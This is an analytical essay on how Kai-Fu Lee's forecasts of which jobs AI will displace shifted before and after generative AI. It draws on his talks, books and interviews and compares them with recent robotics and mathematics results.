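# Kai-Fu Lee on which jobs AI threatens, before and after generative AI

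## The jobs Lee called safe before ChatGPT, 2017 to 2021

Kai-Fu Lee is a computer scientist and investor who has spent much of the past decade forecasting which jobs artificial intelligence (AI) will take. He earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 1988 for work on speech recognition, worked at Apple and Microsoft, and ran Google's business in China from 2005 to 2009. He now chairs the investment firm Sinovation Ventures and heads 01.AI, an AI company he founded. Before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, he told audiences that AI would take routine work, in offices as well as factories, and that work that depends on creativity, strategy or care for other people would mostly remain. Since then he has said that some creative and strategic work is also at risk.

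### One machine, one task

When Lee wrote about AI in this period, he meant deep learning. A deep learning program trains on a very large number of past cases from one field, each with a known outcome, until it predicts new outcomes better than people can. In *We Are Here To Create*, an essay for the website Edge, Lee (2018) described the result as an optimizer that does one thing extremely well. This kind of AI, called narrow AI, has no common sense and can't be taught a second field on top of the first. A person has to choose the quantity it should raise or lower, such as the rate of unpaid loans or the minutes users spend in an app, because it has no aims of its own.

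Lee's standard example of a job AI could do was the loan officer's. In *A Blueprint for Coexistence with Artificial Intelligence*, he described Smart Finance, a company in his firm's portfolio whose phone app does a loan officer's work. The company lost money at first because too many borrowers defaulted, but the rate of bad loans fell sharply as data accumulated. According to Lee, the app then made decisions in seconds, more accurately than a loan officer who took hours, and was on course to make about 30 million loans in a year.

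A human loan officer weighs a few crude measures, such as income, age and credit score. Lee (2018) explained in *The Human Promise of the AI Revolution*, published in the Wall Street Journal, that an algorithm has the advantage because it can weigh thousands of weaker signs, such as the applicant's web browser or how often they buy groceries. In a January 2019 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, he said that even the charge left in a phone's battery correlates slightly with repayment.

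The example yields a test for other jobs, which Lee explained most fully in a 2018 podcast interview, *Episode 74* of Voices in AI. AI suits tasks that stay within one domain, have produced a large amount of data labelled with the right outcome, and involve new cases that resemble the old ones. Much of banking, insurance and stock trading meets these conditions, but work that depends on creativity, strategy, thinking across domains, common sense or emotion does not. Lee added that he was describing what AI is technically capable of, not actual employment, which also depends on factors such as unions, pensions and regulation. Sinovation Ventures attaches the same caveat to the forecast in his book that AI could "technically" replace 40 to 50 percent of American jobs, though Lee did not repeat the caveat in every interview.

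Lee relied on history to judge how long the test would hold. In the Edge essay he counted a single breakthrough of the deep-learning kind since 1957, "one time out of sixty years". He argued that its applications could multiply quickly, but that nobody could extrapolate from them to a stream of new inventions. The Stanford AI Lab recorded the same count from a talk he gave there. He was more guarded at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said his premise that no second deep learning was coming might well be wrong. Another breakthrough within ten years was possible, he said, though he did not know how likely.

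Lee's lists of safe jobs reflect what the methods of 2018 could not do. He acknowledged this limit in the Wall Street Journal, where he called the best-protected jobs safe "at least for now". Four months later, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Powerful—And Misunderstood. Here's How We Can Protect Workers*, Lee (2019) dropped the qualification and told readers of TIME that four types of job were "not at risk at all".

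### Creation, strategy and care

In May 2017 Lee told Quartz that art and beauty are very hard to replicate with AI, and suggested that it might be time for some people to switch to the humanities and liberal arts. But the same article reported that Google was already working on AI that sketches, and Sony on AI that generates music.

The Blueprint essay probably dates from about then, since it shares a passage on tour guides, concierges, bartenders and sushi chefs with a commencement speech Lee gave at Columbia University that same week. Creative work plays only a small part in it. Lee thought that retraining people for jobs a step or two ahead of the machines would help an "infinitesimal" number compared with those who would lose their work. One of his examples was the accountant who dreams of becoming a comedian. For everyone else, he proposed service work done with love. So he already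 thought that creative jobs were safe but that there were far too few of them.

By March 2018 Lee had made creation central to his argument. In the Edge essay he proposed that people exist to create and to love, and he counted a broad range of work as creation, including science, cures for diseases, books, films, storytelling and even a brilliant job in marketing. Lee (2018), in *How AI can save our humanity*, a talk at that year's TED conference, said that creative jobs were the protected ones "because AI can optimize but not create". In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, an interview about his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), he said that people can conceptualize, strategize and create, and that AI cannot. His point there was mostly gloomy, because he said most jobs require none of these abilities. His examples were truck driving, telemarketing, dishwashing,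 fruit picking and assembly-line work.

The TIME article gives a reason for each kind of safety. Scientists, novelists and artists invent, Lee wrote, and AI cannot, because someone has to give it a goal to optimize. Executives, diplomats and economists deal with problems that run across many domains, so no single pool of data covers them. Teachers, nannies and doctors need compassion and trust, which AI does not have. (The remaining type was jobs that did not exist yet.)

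Lee's argument about creativity is the weakest of these. A program that cannot choose its own goal might still write a serviceable story or advertisement if a person supplied one. To rule that out, Lee needed to show that nobody could turn "a good story" into something a machine can optimize. He began such an argument in WBUR's *What Does The Future Of Tech Hold?* (2018), where he called AI a number cruncher and encouraged people toward tasks that nobody can score as right or wrong, profit or loss, but he was talking about nurses, teachers and social workers.

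It is also unclear how broadly Lee defined "creative" work. The podcast host asked him about AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and whether its 37th move in one game was creative. AlphaGo's makers estimated that a human player had a one in ten thousand chance of choosing that move. Kai-Fu Lee said it was not creative, because he set a high bar, giving as examples the next Picasso, the next cure for cancer and a new theory in physics. That standard would exclude nearly everyone who writes, designs or markets for a living from the protected group, while the looser usage in the Edge essay would include them.

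Lee gave two reasons for calling care jobs safe. When an audience member at the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that developers were already building counselling apps, he first replied that putting a paranoid person at ease is not a measurable target in the way that a default rate is. He then added that even if he was wrong and AI did an acceptable job, many people would refuse it, which should give those jobs at least a couple of decades. He hardly used the second reason for novelists and strategists. Apart from a passing line in Quartz about human authenticity in art, he based their safety on the limits of what AI could do.

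### The job chart

Lee put creativity and care together in a chart of mental work. One axis runs from optimization to creativity or strategy, the other from little human contact to much. At TED he named this second axis compassion, love or empathy. The two axes make four quadrants, and he had a forecast for each:

- **Optimization, little contact.** AI takes these jobs whole. Lee gave insurance adjusters as an example in the Wall Street Journal.
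- **Optimization, much contact.** AI does many of the core tasks and a person stays to deal with the customer or patient. His examples were bartenders and doctors. A doctor of this kind would leave most of the diagnosis to the machine and spend the time listening and explaining.
- **Creativity or strategy, little contact.** AI becomes a tool. At TED Lee expected it to make scientists, artists, musicians and writers more creative than before.
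- **Creativity or strategy, much contact.** These are the jobs in which people can always set themselves apart from AI, since they draw on both of the things it lacks.

Five occupations show how the chart works.

| Job | Mental work | Human contact | Lee's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Optimization | Little | AI replaces the job outright |
| Novelist | Creativity | Little | Safe, with AI as a tool |
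| Software engineer | Creativity, with routine coding nearer to optimization | Little | Safe |
| Teacher | Mixed | Much | AI takes the drills, the teacher becomes a mentor |
| Chief executive | Strategy | Much | Safe |

The quadrant placements of the loan officer, the novelist and the chief executive follow directly from what Lee said about those jobs, but the teacher fits in two quadrants. Lee told the Council on Foreign Relations that exams, homework, pronunciation and math drills made up about 60 percent of a teacher's job, and that AI could do all of that work, leaving more time for mentoring. Yet at TED he asked whether the world wouldn't need ten times more teachers.

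The software engineer's place among the safe jobs is inferred from a list Lee published in the autumn of 2018. It is also the job that fits least well there. There is plenty of existing code to learn from, and a program either works or fails, so much everyday programming arguably passes Lee's own loan-officer test.

Lee (2018) listed ten safe jobs in *10 jobs that are safe in an AI world*, a post on LinkedIn. Dr. Ben Kim's *Dr. Kai-Fu Lee on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the entries: psychiatry and social work, physical therapy, compassionate medical care, AI research and engineering, fiction writing, teaching, criminal defense law, computer science and engineering, scientific research, and management. The list rests on four limits of AI. AI cannot create or plan strategy and lacks empathy, two limits that also appear in the chart. It also cannot do complex physical work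 that needs precise hand-eye coordination, and it copes badly with spaces it has not seen before, such as a living room where the objects keep moving. Management made the list largely because it involves motivating, negotiating and persuading, and the summary contains little about strategy.

### Office work at risk

Lee did not consider office work safe as a class. In the Blueprint essay he expected software to replace the core functions of bank tellers, telephone salespeople, paralegals, reporters, stock traders, research analysts and radiologists. In the Edge essay he added accountants, translators, brokers and customer support. At TED he included hematologists, the doctors who specialize in blood. getAbstract's *10 Jobs That Artificial Intelligence Will Soon Make Obsolete* summarizes a 2018 article Lee wrote for the Chinese site Huxiu, in which he named ten jobs he believed AI would do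 in the near future.

Many of the jobs Lee considered exposed are similar to ones he called safe. The pairs, with the exposed job first, include reporters who write short articles and novelists, research analysts and economists, radiologists and doctors at the bedside, and telemarketers and salespeople whom customers trust. The LinkedIn list makes the same distinction within law. Lee wrote that top lawyers had nothing to worry about because they reason across domains, win clients' trust and persuade juries. He considered document review, contracts and small cases exposed, and legal fees high enough to make AI paralegals and AI junior lawyers worth building. He did not explain in that passage how anyone would become a top lawyer once software did the junior work.

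Lee expected these changes to be gradual. In the podcast, he guessed that AI could do perhaps 10 percent of paralegals' work in 2018, 50 percent ten years later and 80 percent in fifty years. As that share rose, the remaining work would require fewer people. The host, Byron Reese, objected that technology often increases the demand for workers. He said cash machines had made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired more tellers, and free machine translation had increased the demand for human translators. Lee replied that translators would benefit only while the software was imperfect, and he predicted that their numbers would fall within five years.

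Lee also thought Reese was wrong about where job losses would come from. A loan officer's job can disappear without the bank automating it, if customers switch to a lending app and the bank loses their business.

### Algorithms before robots

Lee appears to have thought that AI would affect offices before factories and kitchens, which matters for judging how new his later views are. The best evidence is a passage of *AI Superpowers* quoted second-hand by Unearned Wisdom, a book-summary site. In it, Lee argues that algorithms are far easier to build than intelligent robots, and that algorithms can easily beat people at predictions from data while robots still cannot do a hotel maid's cleaning work. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. The paradox is that tasks people find intellectually demanding are often easy for machines, while ordinary movement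 is hard.

In talks from the same period, Lee described AI developing in the same order. At the Council on Foreign Relations he described four waves of AI, the first running on the data of internet companies and the second on the records of businesses such as banks and insurers. The third gives AI eyes and ears, through cameras and microphones, and only the fourth gives it arms and legs. In the podcast Lee said that AI was already suited to routine processing of numbers, data and text, and that many routine blue-collar jobs would follow as AI extended into robotics.

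Lee's ordering of technologies does not amount to a forecast that office workers will suffer first or most. In a Wall Street Journal essay adapted from the book, he wrote that AI would hit many white-collar professionals "just as hard" as factory workers, which is a claim about severity, not timing. His comments to Quartz in 2017 point slightly the other way. He said that jobs requiring less than five seconds of thought, such as those of receptionists and factory workers, would be among the first to go, followed by those of bankers, traders and insurance adjusters.

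Lee also did not think a job was safe just because it was manual. In the podcast he listed workers whose jobs his portfolio companies were trying to automate, including dishwashers, fruit pickers, fast-food workers, loan officers and telemarketers. One of those companies was building a robotic dishwasher for restaurants. At the Council on Foreign Relations he put its price at $300,000 and estimated that a restaurant with five human dishwashers would recover the cost in a year and a half. He did exempt plumbers, who have to move around, talk to people and deal with pipes that differ from house to house. Assembly-line workers stay in one place and do the same thing all day, and he thought they outnumbered plumbers.

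The engineering argument for expecting AI to displace office workers before manual workers was in print by 2018. That order is harder to find stated explicitly in Lee's essays and interviews of the time, where he mostly said that AI would hit both groups.

Lee held to that in *AI 2041*, a book of stories and essays he wrote with the novelist Chen Qiufan. Lee and Chen (2021) predicted disruption for "blue- and white-collar workers alike", with AI doing everything from underwriting loans to building homes. Parsons (2021), in *Twenty Years From Now*, an article for the Computer History Museum that October, described Lee's predictions about work as sobering but his view of the future as optimistic. In GZERO Media's *How robots will change the job market*, an interview about the book, Lee still expected the worst disruption in routine occupations, and still thought that moving people into jobs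 that need human empathy could soften it.

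## The jobs Lee has put first in line since ChatGPT

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a very large amount of text and that people can then use for many tasks without building a separate system for each. The same model can draft a letter, write code, summarize a contract and plan a project. These programs, and those that produce images, sound and video, are called generative AI. Lee's forecasts up to 2021 assumed instead that every new field needed a new system and its own data.

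### One model for many tasks

Lee described a break between the older "AI 1.0" and the new "AI 2.0" in a talk on March 14, 2023, at the Beijing headquarters of his firm, Sinovation Ventures, which wrote up the talk on its website. To use AI 1.0, a company had to collect and label its own data at great expense, and the resulting models stayed isolated from one another. Lee thought this explained why most AI 1.0 companies spent heavily on research and kept losing money. AI 2.0 starts from a single foundation model, which learns from unlabelled data across many fields and needs only some adjustment for each task. Lee drew the same contrast that May in *Proper use of AI can empower China's high-quality development in new era* (Lee, 2023), an opinion piece for the news agency Xinhua.

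To show how a model can learn without labels, Lee asked his Beijing audience to imagine an AI that reads the first nine chapters of a book, guesses the tenth, and checks its guess against the real one. After some ten million books, its guesses are good. In a February 2024 talk to the Economic Club of New York, he said developers feed a model all the text they can find and have it repeatedly predict the next word. The model can store only part of what it reads, so it can't just memorize the text, and Lee said this forces it to learn to categorize and infer.

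This removed two of the three conditions in Lee's loan-officer test. The work no longer had to stay within one domain, and nobody had to label the outcomes, because the next word in the text is the right answer. Lee kept the third condition, that new cases should resemble old ones, and by 2026 most of his career advice depended on it.

Next-word prediction also undercut his reasons for calling creative and strategic work safe. He had argued that AI could not invent because a person had to give it a goal. A person still has to, but the model can write a story without anyone defining a good one, because it imitates stories people have already written. In 2019 he considered executives and economists safe because no single pool of data covered their problems, but a foundation model's data covers nearly every field that people write about.

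In New York, Lee put the best system at roughly "IQ 300", though he said this was "not IQ exactly". He meant that matching it would take a few hundred PhDs in a room, with each question passed to the right expert. He still used the same number in December 2026, after nearly three more years of progress, so it is better read as a figure of speech than a measurement.

### Routine writing before original writing

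At first Lee changed his account of the technology much more than his list of jobs. In the March 2023 talk he expected the most creative people to gain from the new tools, while AI took over repetitive work, including a high proportion of white-collar jobs. People in those jobs would have to move to more creative fields. He also said that AI 2.0 was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it could not fully reproduce creativity, strategic thinking, common sense across domains, self-awareness, empathy or love.

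That list is nearly the same as his 2018 list, and it fits badly with the rest of the talk, in which he said foundation models have knowledge that crosses domains. Knowledge is different from common sense, but he had considered strategy safe partly because it crossed domains, and he kept it on the safe list after that reason had weakened.

That June, a column in the Taiwanese technology paper DIGITIMES paraphrased Lee as saying that columnists for The New Yorker are difficult to replace but people who compile news are not, and that radiologists are more exposed than general practitioners. It paraphrased his reason too, that jobs needing complex decisions and reasoning will hold out in the short term. The column also called telecom customer service easy to replace and cited layoffs at British Telecom and Vodafone, though it is unclear whether that part comes from Lee.

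Neither comparison was much of a departure, because Lee had considered reporters and radiologists exposed since 2017. He went further around the start of 2025 in *人民日报专访李开复*, an interview by Xu, Cheng, Chen and colleagues for the English service of People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. To illustrate the reach of AI, he listed the steps in the interviewers' own job: finding a topic, choosing whom to interview, arranging the meeting, preparing and asking the questions, and turning the answers into an article or a video. "In the future, all of this can be one step at a time automated," he told them. Before ChatGPT he had singled out reporters who wrote short articles, but now he also included choosing a topic and framing the questions, the parts of journalism that take judgment.

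Lee was more optimistic about other professions in the same interview. He said AI could make lawyers five or ten times more productive by doing much of their writing, and could do the same for accountants by handling routine calculations. He also said machines could handle 99 percent of customer service. He described these as productivity gains and did not say how many lawyers or accountants would lose their jobs. That depends on how much more legal and accounting work clients would buy once it got cheaper, a point Byron Reese had pressed him on in 2018.

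Lee still exempted original work, and this was his clearest statement of the exemption in his own words. He said outstanding artists and researchers could carry on because AI learns from data, while they come up with concepts that did not exist before. He admitted that they were a relatively small group. In 2018 he had wavered between a broad meaning of "creative" and one reserved for the next Picasso. By 2025 he was using the narrow meaning, which leaves most people who write or draw for a living outside the exemption.

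### Offices before manual work

Lee took longer to say that office workers would lose their jobs first. In *AI 2041* and in an interview about it with PBS, he had predicted that AI would displace both blue-collar and white-collar jobs, "especially those that are routine", without saying which would go first. After he spoke at a forum on May 19, 2023, Caixin's *Prepare Now for the Impact of Artificial Intelligence, AI Pioneer Urges* (2023) reported that he expected AI 2.0 to replace most "repetitive manual labor". The emphasis on manual work is odd, since the technology's best-known product was a chatbot. The Chinese write-up of his March talk used a general term for repetitive work and singled out white-collar jobs, so "manual" may have come from the translation.

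His New York talk is the fullest statement in his own words. The moderator, Caroline Hyde of Bloomberg TV, asked which industries would adopt generative AI first. Lee named human resources, legal, finance and the back office, departments that nearly every company has, along with assistants and people who copy and paste all day. Each of their tasks is "a little bit different", he said, but AI can easily learn to do them. He added customer service and the early stage of sales, where staff look for prospects, but left out the part of sales that depends on relationships.

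In making these choices, Lee took into account that the models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. He thought the first uses would have to be ones where such errors were tolerable, such as drafting documents, because a human remains the author and checks the facts.

Lee was impatient with executives who promised to move their routine workers to more complex tasks. "Well, how many more complex things are there?" he asked. He also doubted that a company would train a routine worker when it could hire someone who already knew how to do the job. He worried most about poorer countries in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America, where many people do routine work and there are no large AI companies to tax.

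All this put routine office work first among the uses of generative AI, but did not compare it with work in factories or on building sites. Lee made that comparison a month later, at Fortune's Innovation Forum in Hong Kong. Ma (2024), in *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*, reported him as saying that AI would likely eliminate white-collar jobs faster than blue-collar ones, and that this was a very significant problem. Ma paraphrases Lee here and gives no reason for the claim.

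Lee had already given one in New York, while discussing robots. Language models could learn from thousands of years of writing, but no comparable record of the physical world exists, so robots will have to move around, touch things and take measurements to create one. He compared them to the cars that Google sent out to photograph streets for its maps. Robots of this sort were "definitely not for this year". He had reached the same conclusion in *AI Superpowers*, that algorithms are easier to build than capable robots, but the shortage of data gives a more specific reason for it.

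By August 2026 he was giving career advice based on this order. At a launch for his new book at Peking University, he said that AI was overwhelming the human brain but not yet human muscle, and that open-ended blue-collar work would be relatively hard to replace for the next five to ten years, according to the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网's *李开复：AI时代 人的优势在“右脑” 做出数据不能预测的事情* (2026). Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026), an account of the same event, reports that he advised people to avoid fields with a lot of data, where humans cannot compete, and closed fields, where the work follows a fixed pattern. He gave the factory assembly line as an example of a closed field, and plumbing and air-conditioner repair as examples of open ones.

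"White-collar before blue-collar" is therefore only a rough summary of his view. He considers an assembly-line worker about as exposed as an accountant, and he already treated the plumber as an exception in 2019. The plumber is protected because every house is different, which is another form of the surviving condition of the loan-officer test. That protection lasts only until robots catch up.

The American publisher uses stronger language to describe the English version of Lee's book, *AI Native* (2026). It says that AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, finish the workday of the smartest humans in less time than a coffee break "across nearly all white-collar industries". This is advertising copy, not evidence of what agents do in real offices. The British publisher lists the idea that "AI will let us shrink the workforce" among four lies that chief executives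 hear. Two and a half years earlier, in New York, Lee had recommended AI to executives with a story about a company that shrank its workforce by more than a third.

### Creative and strategic work

Lee comes closest to saying that AI takes creative jobs in his story about a company in China that makes "very ordinary games." He said it went from 1,300 people to 800 in one month by having AI generate all its images. "They replaced the graphic artists," he said, and he told the audience that a cut of that size and speed should appeal to them.

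In 2018 Lee expected AI to be a tool for artists. He did not mention that forecast in New York, and he may have seen no conflict, since "very ordinary" artwork falls well short of Picasso's. The story is weak evidence because Lee did not name the company and was speaking as an investor in AI and the head of a company that builds it. But it shows that by early 2024 he knew of heavy job losses in a creative occupation and regarded them as a success.

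His March 2023 talk helps explain why such artists might be exposed early. Lee expected automation to come in three stages. In the first, people work alongside AI and correct what it writes or draws. In the second, AI runs by itself in industries that can tolerate errors, such as ad placement, e-commerce, search engines and game production. In the third, it enters fields that cannot tolerate mistakes, with AI doctors and AI teachers. This order ranks work by how much harm a mistake does. Bad artwork in a game harms nobody, so a good deal of commercial creative work should be automated before medicine. Lee did not draw that conclusion, and at the end of the talk he still assigned creativity to humans.

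Lee moved strategy to the threatened side in a video interview for Fortune's Brainstorm Tech International conference in Macau on December 2, 2026. Ganglani (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*, quoted him as saying that the work most at risk was "pretty much left brain things", along with "a lot of execution". Lee uses "left brain" as shorthand for analysis and execution, and "right brain" for empathy, taste, vision and invention. Ganglani listed the left-brain things as analytical work, brainstorming and strategy, but did not quote Lee using those words. Lee named no occupations in the published remarks. Management consultants and market analysts seem obvious candidates, but that is an inference.

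Even with that caution, Lee's view of strategy had changed considerably. His 2018 chart put creativity and strategy together at the human end of an axis, and in October 2021 the Computer History Museum summed up his view by writing that AI "is not strategic or creative, and it cannot love". By the end of 2026 he placed strategy among the work suited to machines, but still left invention to humans.

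Brainstorming is the strangest item on the new list, because coming up with many ideas is much of what people mean by creativity. In August, Lee gave the iPhone, the reusable rocket and ChatGPT itself as examples of what AI could not have thought of. By that standard, coming up with dozens of possible slogans is left-brain work, so brainstorming's place on the list makes more sense.

Lee puts routine office work first, and does not say in any of these talks or interviews that creative jobs will go before it. He sees creative workers as threatened when their work is ordinary enough for a model to imitate, but he has never ranked them as a group.

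### Wrong about speed, or about creativity?

Lee has been open about his surprise. According to TIME, in 2018 he expected AGI, meaning AI that outdoes people at most mental work, to take decades more. "By some measures, we've already achieved it," he told the magazine for a September 2023 profile. Six months earlier, he had said in Beijing that AI 2.0 did not mean AGI had arrived, and in the People's Daily interview he hoped it would arrive within the coming decade. He was clearly using more than one definition of AGI, so these remarks don't reliably show how much his view of the technology had changed.

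Hyde asked Lee in New York how someone who had worked on AI for so long could be caught off guard. Lee said that a chapter of *AI 2041* had described the power of generative AI and that its scenarios were coming true, but that he "didn't see it coming this fast". He conceded that it had seemed "inconceivable" to him that general intelligence could emerge from a program that learned to predict the next word, and that he had thought "five or six more huge breakthroughs were needed". He credited OpenAI with having been right and estimated that the result had surprised 99 percent of the AI community.

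In December 2026 he told Fortune that large language models and agents had developed faster than he predicted, and that he now considered his old estimate of job losses very conservative. In New York he had doubted that agents would be powerful in 2024, and they had evidently developed faster than he expected then too. He had thought online shops would fight any agent that bought things for people, because it would reduce the shop to a warehouse.

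Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, once held much the same view of creativity as Lee. Jones (2023), in *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI*, compared two of his appearances at the same Wall Street Journal conference. In 2014 Altman said that no computer system was anywhere near good at cases requiring "judgment or creativity or empathy". In October 2023 he said that "creativity has been easier for AI than people thought". He attributed the mistake to "people", and Jones pointed out that he had been one of them. Altman still acknowledged that people had been wrong about creativity, which Lee has not done in the New York talk, the People's Daily interview or his published remarks to Fortune.

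Lee could fairly defend the forecasts he limited to the AI of the day by saying that he was right about the old methods and that generative AI arrived earlier than he expected. That defense does not work for his 2019 article in TIME, which called the jobs of scientists, novelists, artists and executives safe without any such limit.

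## The jobs Lee still calls safe

Lee set out his current list of safe work in his 2026 book *AI未来已来* ("The AI Future Is Here"), published in China, and in his answers to reporters at its launch at Peking University on August 7. He told them that AI beats people at "left brain" work but has no "right brain". His 2018 job chart treated creativity, strategy and human contact as protection against AI. The right-brain abilities of empathy, taste and invention roughly match that list, except that strategy is missing.

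Some of the jobs he recommends have little to do with the right brain. He thinks plumbers are safe because robots are still clumsy, and that people who manage AI are safe because somebody has to be responsible for what it does.

### Work built on trust

According to Beijing Daily, Lee called moving toward work based on human relationships the most important of his suggestions. His examples were nurses, teachers, tour guides and key-account sales (selling to a company's largest customers). He added insurance and real estate sales, which he expects people to want to do face to face for a long time. He reasoned that people will entrust their future, safety or children only to another person.

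The idea grew out of Lee's diagnosis with fourth-stage lymphoma in September 2013, an experience he drew on in his early Blueprint essay. He imagined a diagnostic program ten times more accurate than any doctor, and a patient who does not want a machine to tell them their odds of dying. A "doctor of love" would talk to the patient instead, visit them at home, and mention that Lee had the same lymphoma and survived. The program would follow the conversation and adjust the treatment. Lee expected these doctors to greatly outnumber today's, and he thought such service jobs could replace many, if not all, of the jobs lost to automation.

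In that essay, Lee considered care work safe because machines have no feelings and cannot love. "Do I think AI can fake it? Yes," he said at Fortune's forum in Hong Kong in March 2024, as Ma reported, but he did not think people would accept the fake for at least the next 50 years. His argument now depended on what patients and customers would tolerate. Lee had used that argument in 2019 too, but only as a fallback, and he had expected people's resistance to last at least a couple of decades. He more than doubled that period over the years when AI's imitation improved most, and gave no evidence for either figure.

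People's refusal to accept machines may not protect these jobs. Someone who would rather have a human tutor or counsellor may still use a program that costs almost nothing and is available at three in the morning, especially if the alternative is nobody. Lee described this mechanism when he explained how loan officers could lose their jobs to an app even if their own bank automated nothing. People who ride in driverless taxis already trust a machine with their safety. The reasons for preferring a human are also stronger in some of Lee's examples than in others. A parent has strong reasons to want a person looking after a child, but many tourists mainly want to know what they are looking at.

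Lee gave a reasonable reply in a People's Daily article a week after the launch. He argued that people with more free time and money will want more of the feeling that somebody truly cares about them, and that such relationships take time and shared experience to build. On this view, demand for human care could grow even while many people accept AI for cheap everyday help, much as people pay for concerts when recordings are nearly free. But somebody has to pay the nurses and teachers of people who can't afford to pay extra for human care. Lee mentioned an idea proposed by others, an allowance for work whose value is hard to measure in revenue. Without something like it, trust mostly protects jobs that serve the better-off.

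### Open-ended manual work

Lee expects open-ended manual work to stay relatively safe for another 5 to 10 years, partly because robots are still immature. A plumber meets different pipes and faults in every home, and Lee thinks nobody can send a robot to deal with that, the Chinese news site The Paper reported. An assembly line, by contrast, is what Lee calls a closed field, where engineers have arranged the work so that the same part arrives in the same position every time.

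Most of this is old. In the Blueprint essay, Lee had already suggested retraining an assembly-line worker as a plumber, on the grounds that plumbing takes more dexterity, and his 2018 list of safe jobs relied partly on how badly AI coped with unfamiliar spaces. What changed is how many people he thinks such work can absorb. He called the number who could make moves like this "infinitesimal" in the essay, but in August 2026 he told the general public that physical work still offered abundant opportunities. He did not explain the difference. (The essay also had robots taking over from construction workers, whose surroundings are hardly more predictable than a plumber's.)

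Recent evidence can test Lee's time horizon. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest robot model on November 10, three months after Lee's talk. It is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid robot running the model worked on active Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. It picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the matching containers, succeeding 96 percent of the time. A second model kept track of the overall job. Google DeepMind described the pilot as a proof of concept and did not disclose the number of trials or the speed of the line.

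This is closed work, so the result fits Lee's contrast well. The robot also doesn't fully replace a worker, because it fails one time in 25 and needs someone nearby.

Results on less regular tasks are mixed but improving fast. Google DeepMind had released the previous version eight days before Lee spoke, and humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports results for a humanoid with five-fingered hands. It tied a trash bag in 44 percent of attempts. It unscrewed a light bulb in 92 percent but screwed one in only 36 percent of the time, and a plumber also has to put things back together. For the November model, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that success rates rose over an earlier baseline from 0 to 93 percent at closing a toolbox lid and from 0 to 52 percent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

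Lee says plumbers are protected because every house is different, which none of those figures measures. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced a task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then scored in ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, so these systems can often succeed in unfamiliar rooms. But the robot was simulated and the models were told what the job was, whereas a plumber often has to find out what is wrong first.

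The same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has also controlled real robots. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) describes tests by the robotics company XDOF, which had two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. The model succeeded in 41.2 percent of attempts, averaged across the tasks, up from 19.6 percent for its predecessor two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to unfold a T-shirt, which other models had tried and failed to do 143 times.

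These results weaken one of Lee's reasons more than his conclusion. In New York in 2024, he argued that robots would lag because nobody had a record of the physical world comparable to the written record. But *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from the robot-software tester Playground, describes an index in which language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system built specifically to control robots. Playground measures progress by the odds that the best system beats a fixed older one. Those odds rose more than ninefold in the three months to November, compared with 2.4-fold in the previous twelve months. If this pace continues, Playground expects the best system to complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test within a year.

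Three months is a short trend, and Playground also reports that robots are slow and that most real-robot tasks remain unsolved. Lee can add that good benchmark results don't make a robot commercially viable. A plumbing robot would have to fit under a sink, cost less than a plumber's visit and avoid causing water damage. Five years of protection still looks plausible on this evidence, but ten looks optimistic, and a teenager choosing a trade needs it to stay safe for longer than that.

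### Invention without data

Lee advised exceptionally talented young people, those who hope to build the next Google or ByteDance, to use their right brain. He thought AI could not have come up with the iPhone, reusable rockets or ChatGPT because no data existed to show they were worth trying.

This is a much narrower category than the one Lee called safe in 2018, when creative work still included books and films. In the People's Daily article, he wrote that every company founded in the previous three months to make short online dramas was built around AI, and that demand for traditional film crews had shrunk sharply. Lee was already claiming before ChatGPT that AI cannot invent, though his examples are more recent.

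Lee's examples are weaker evidence than he suggests. Touchscreen phones, rockets that landed upright and programs that chatted all existed before the products he named. A model trained on data about them might well have suggested a better version, but it could not have supplied the willingness to spend years and a great deal of money on one suggestion out of thousands. Lee also picked three successes and left out inventors who ignored the lack of data and failed.

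Mathematics is a harder test, because a proof nobody has found cannot be in the training data. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November OpenAI released AI solutions to the two big open problems in optimization, as the researcher Sophie Huiberts described them in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). One solution is a new algorithm for linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best plan within fixed limits. Researchers had looked for such an algorithm for decades.

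If Lee means that AI can only rearrange what people have already worked out, these results refute him. But his wording could also mean, more narrowly, that a model cannot learn from data which untried idea deserves the effort. Mathematicians had decided long ago that the famous problems did. They had stated each question exactly and, for Navier–Stokes, attached a prize. A computer could also check the answers. In those respects, solving these problems is more like working on an assembly line than like inventing the iPhone.

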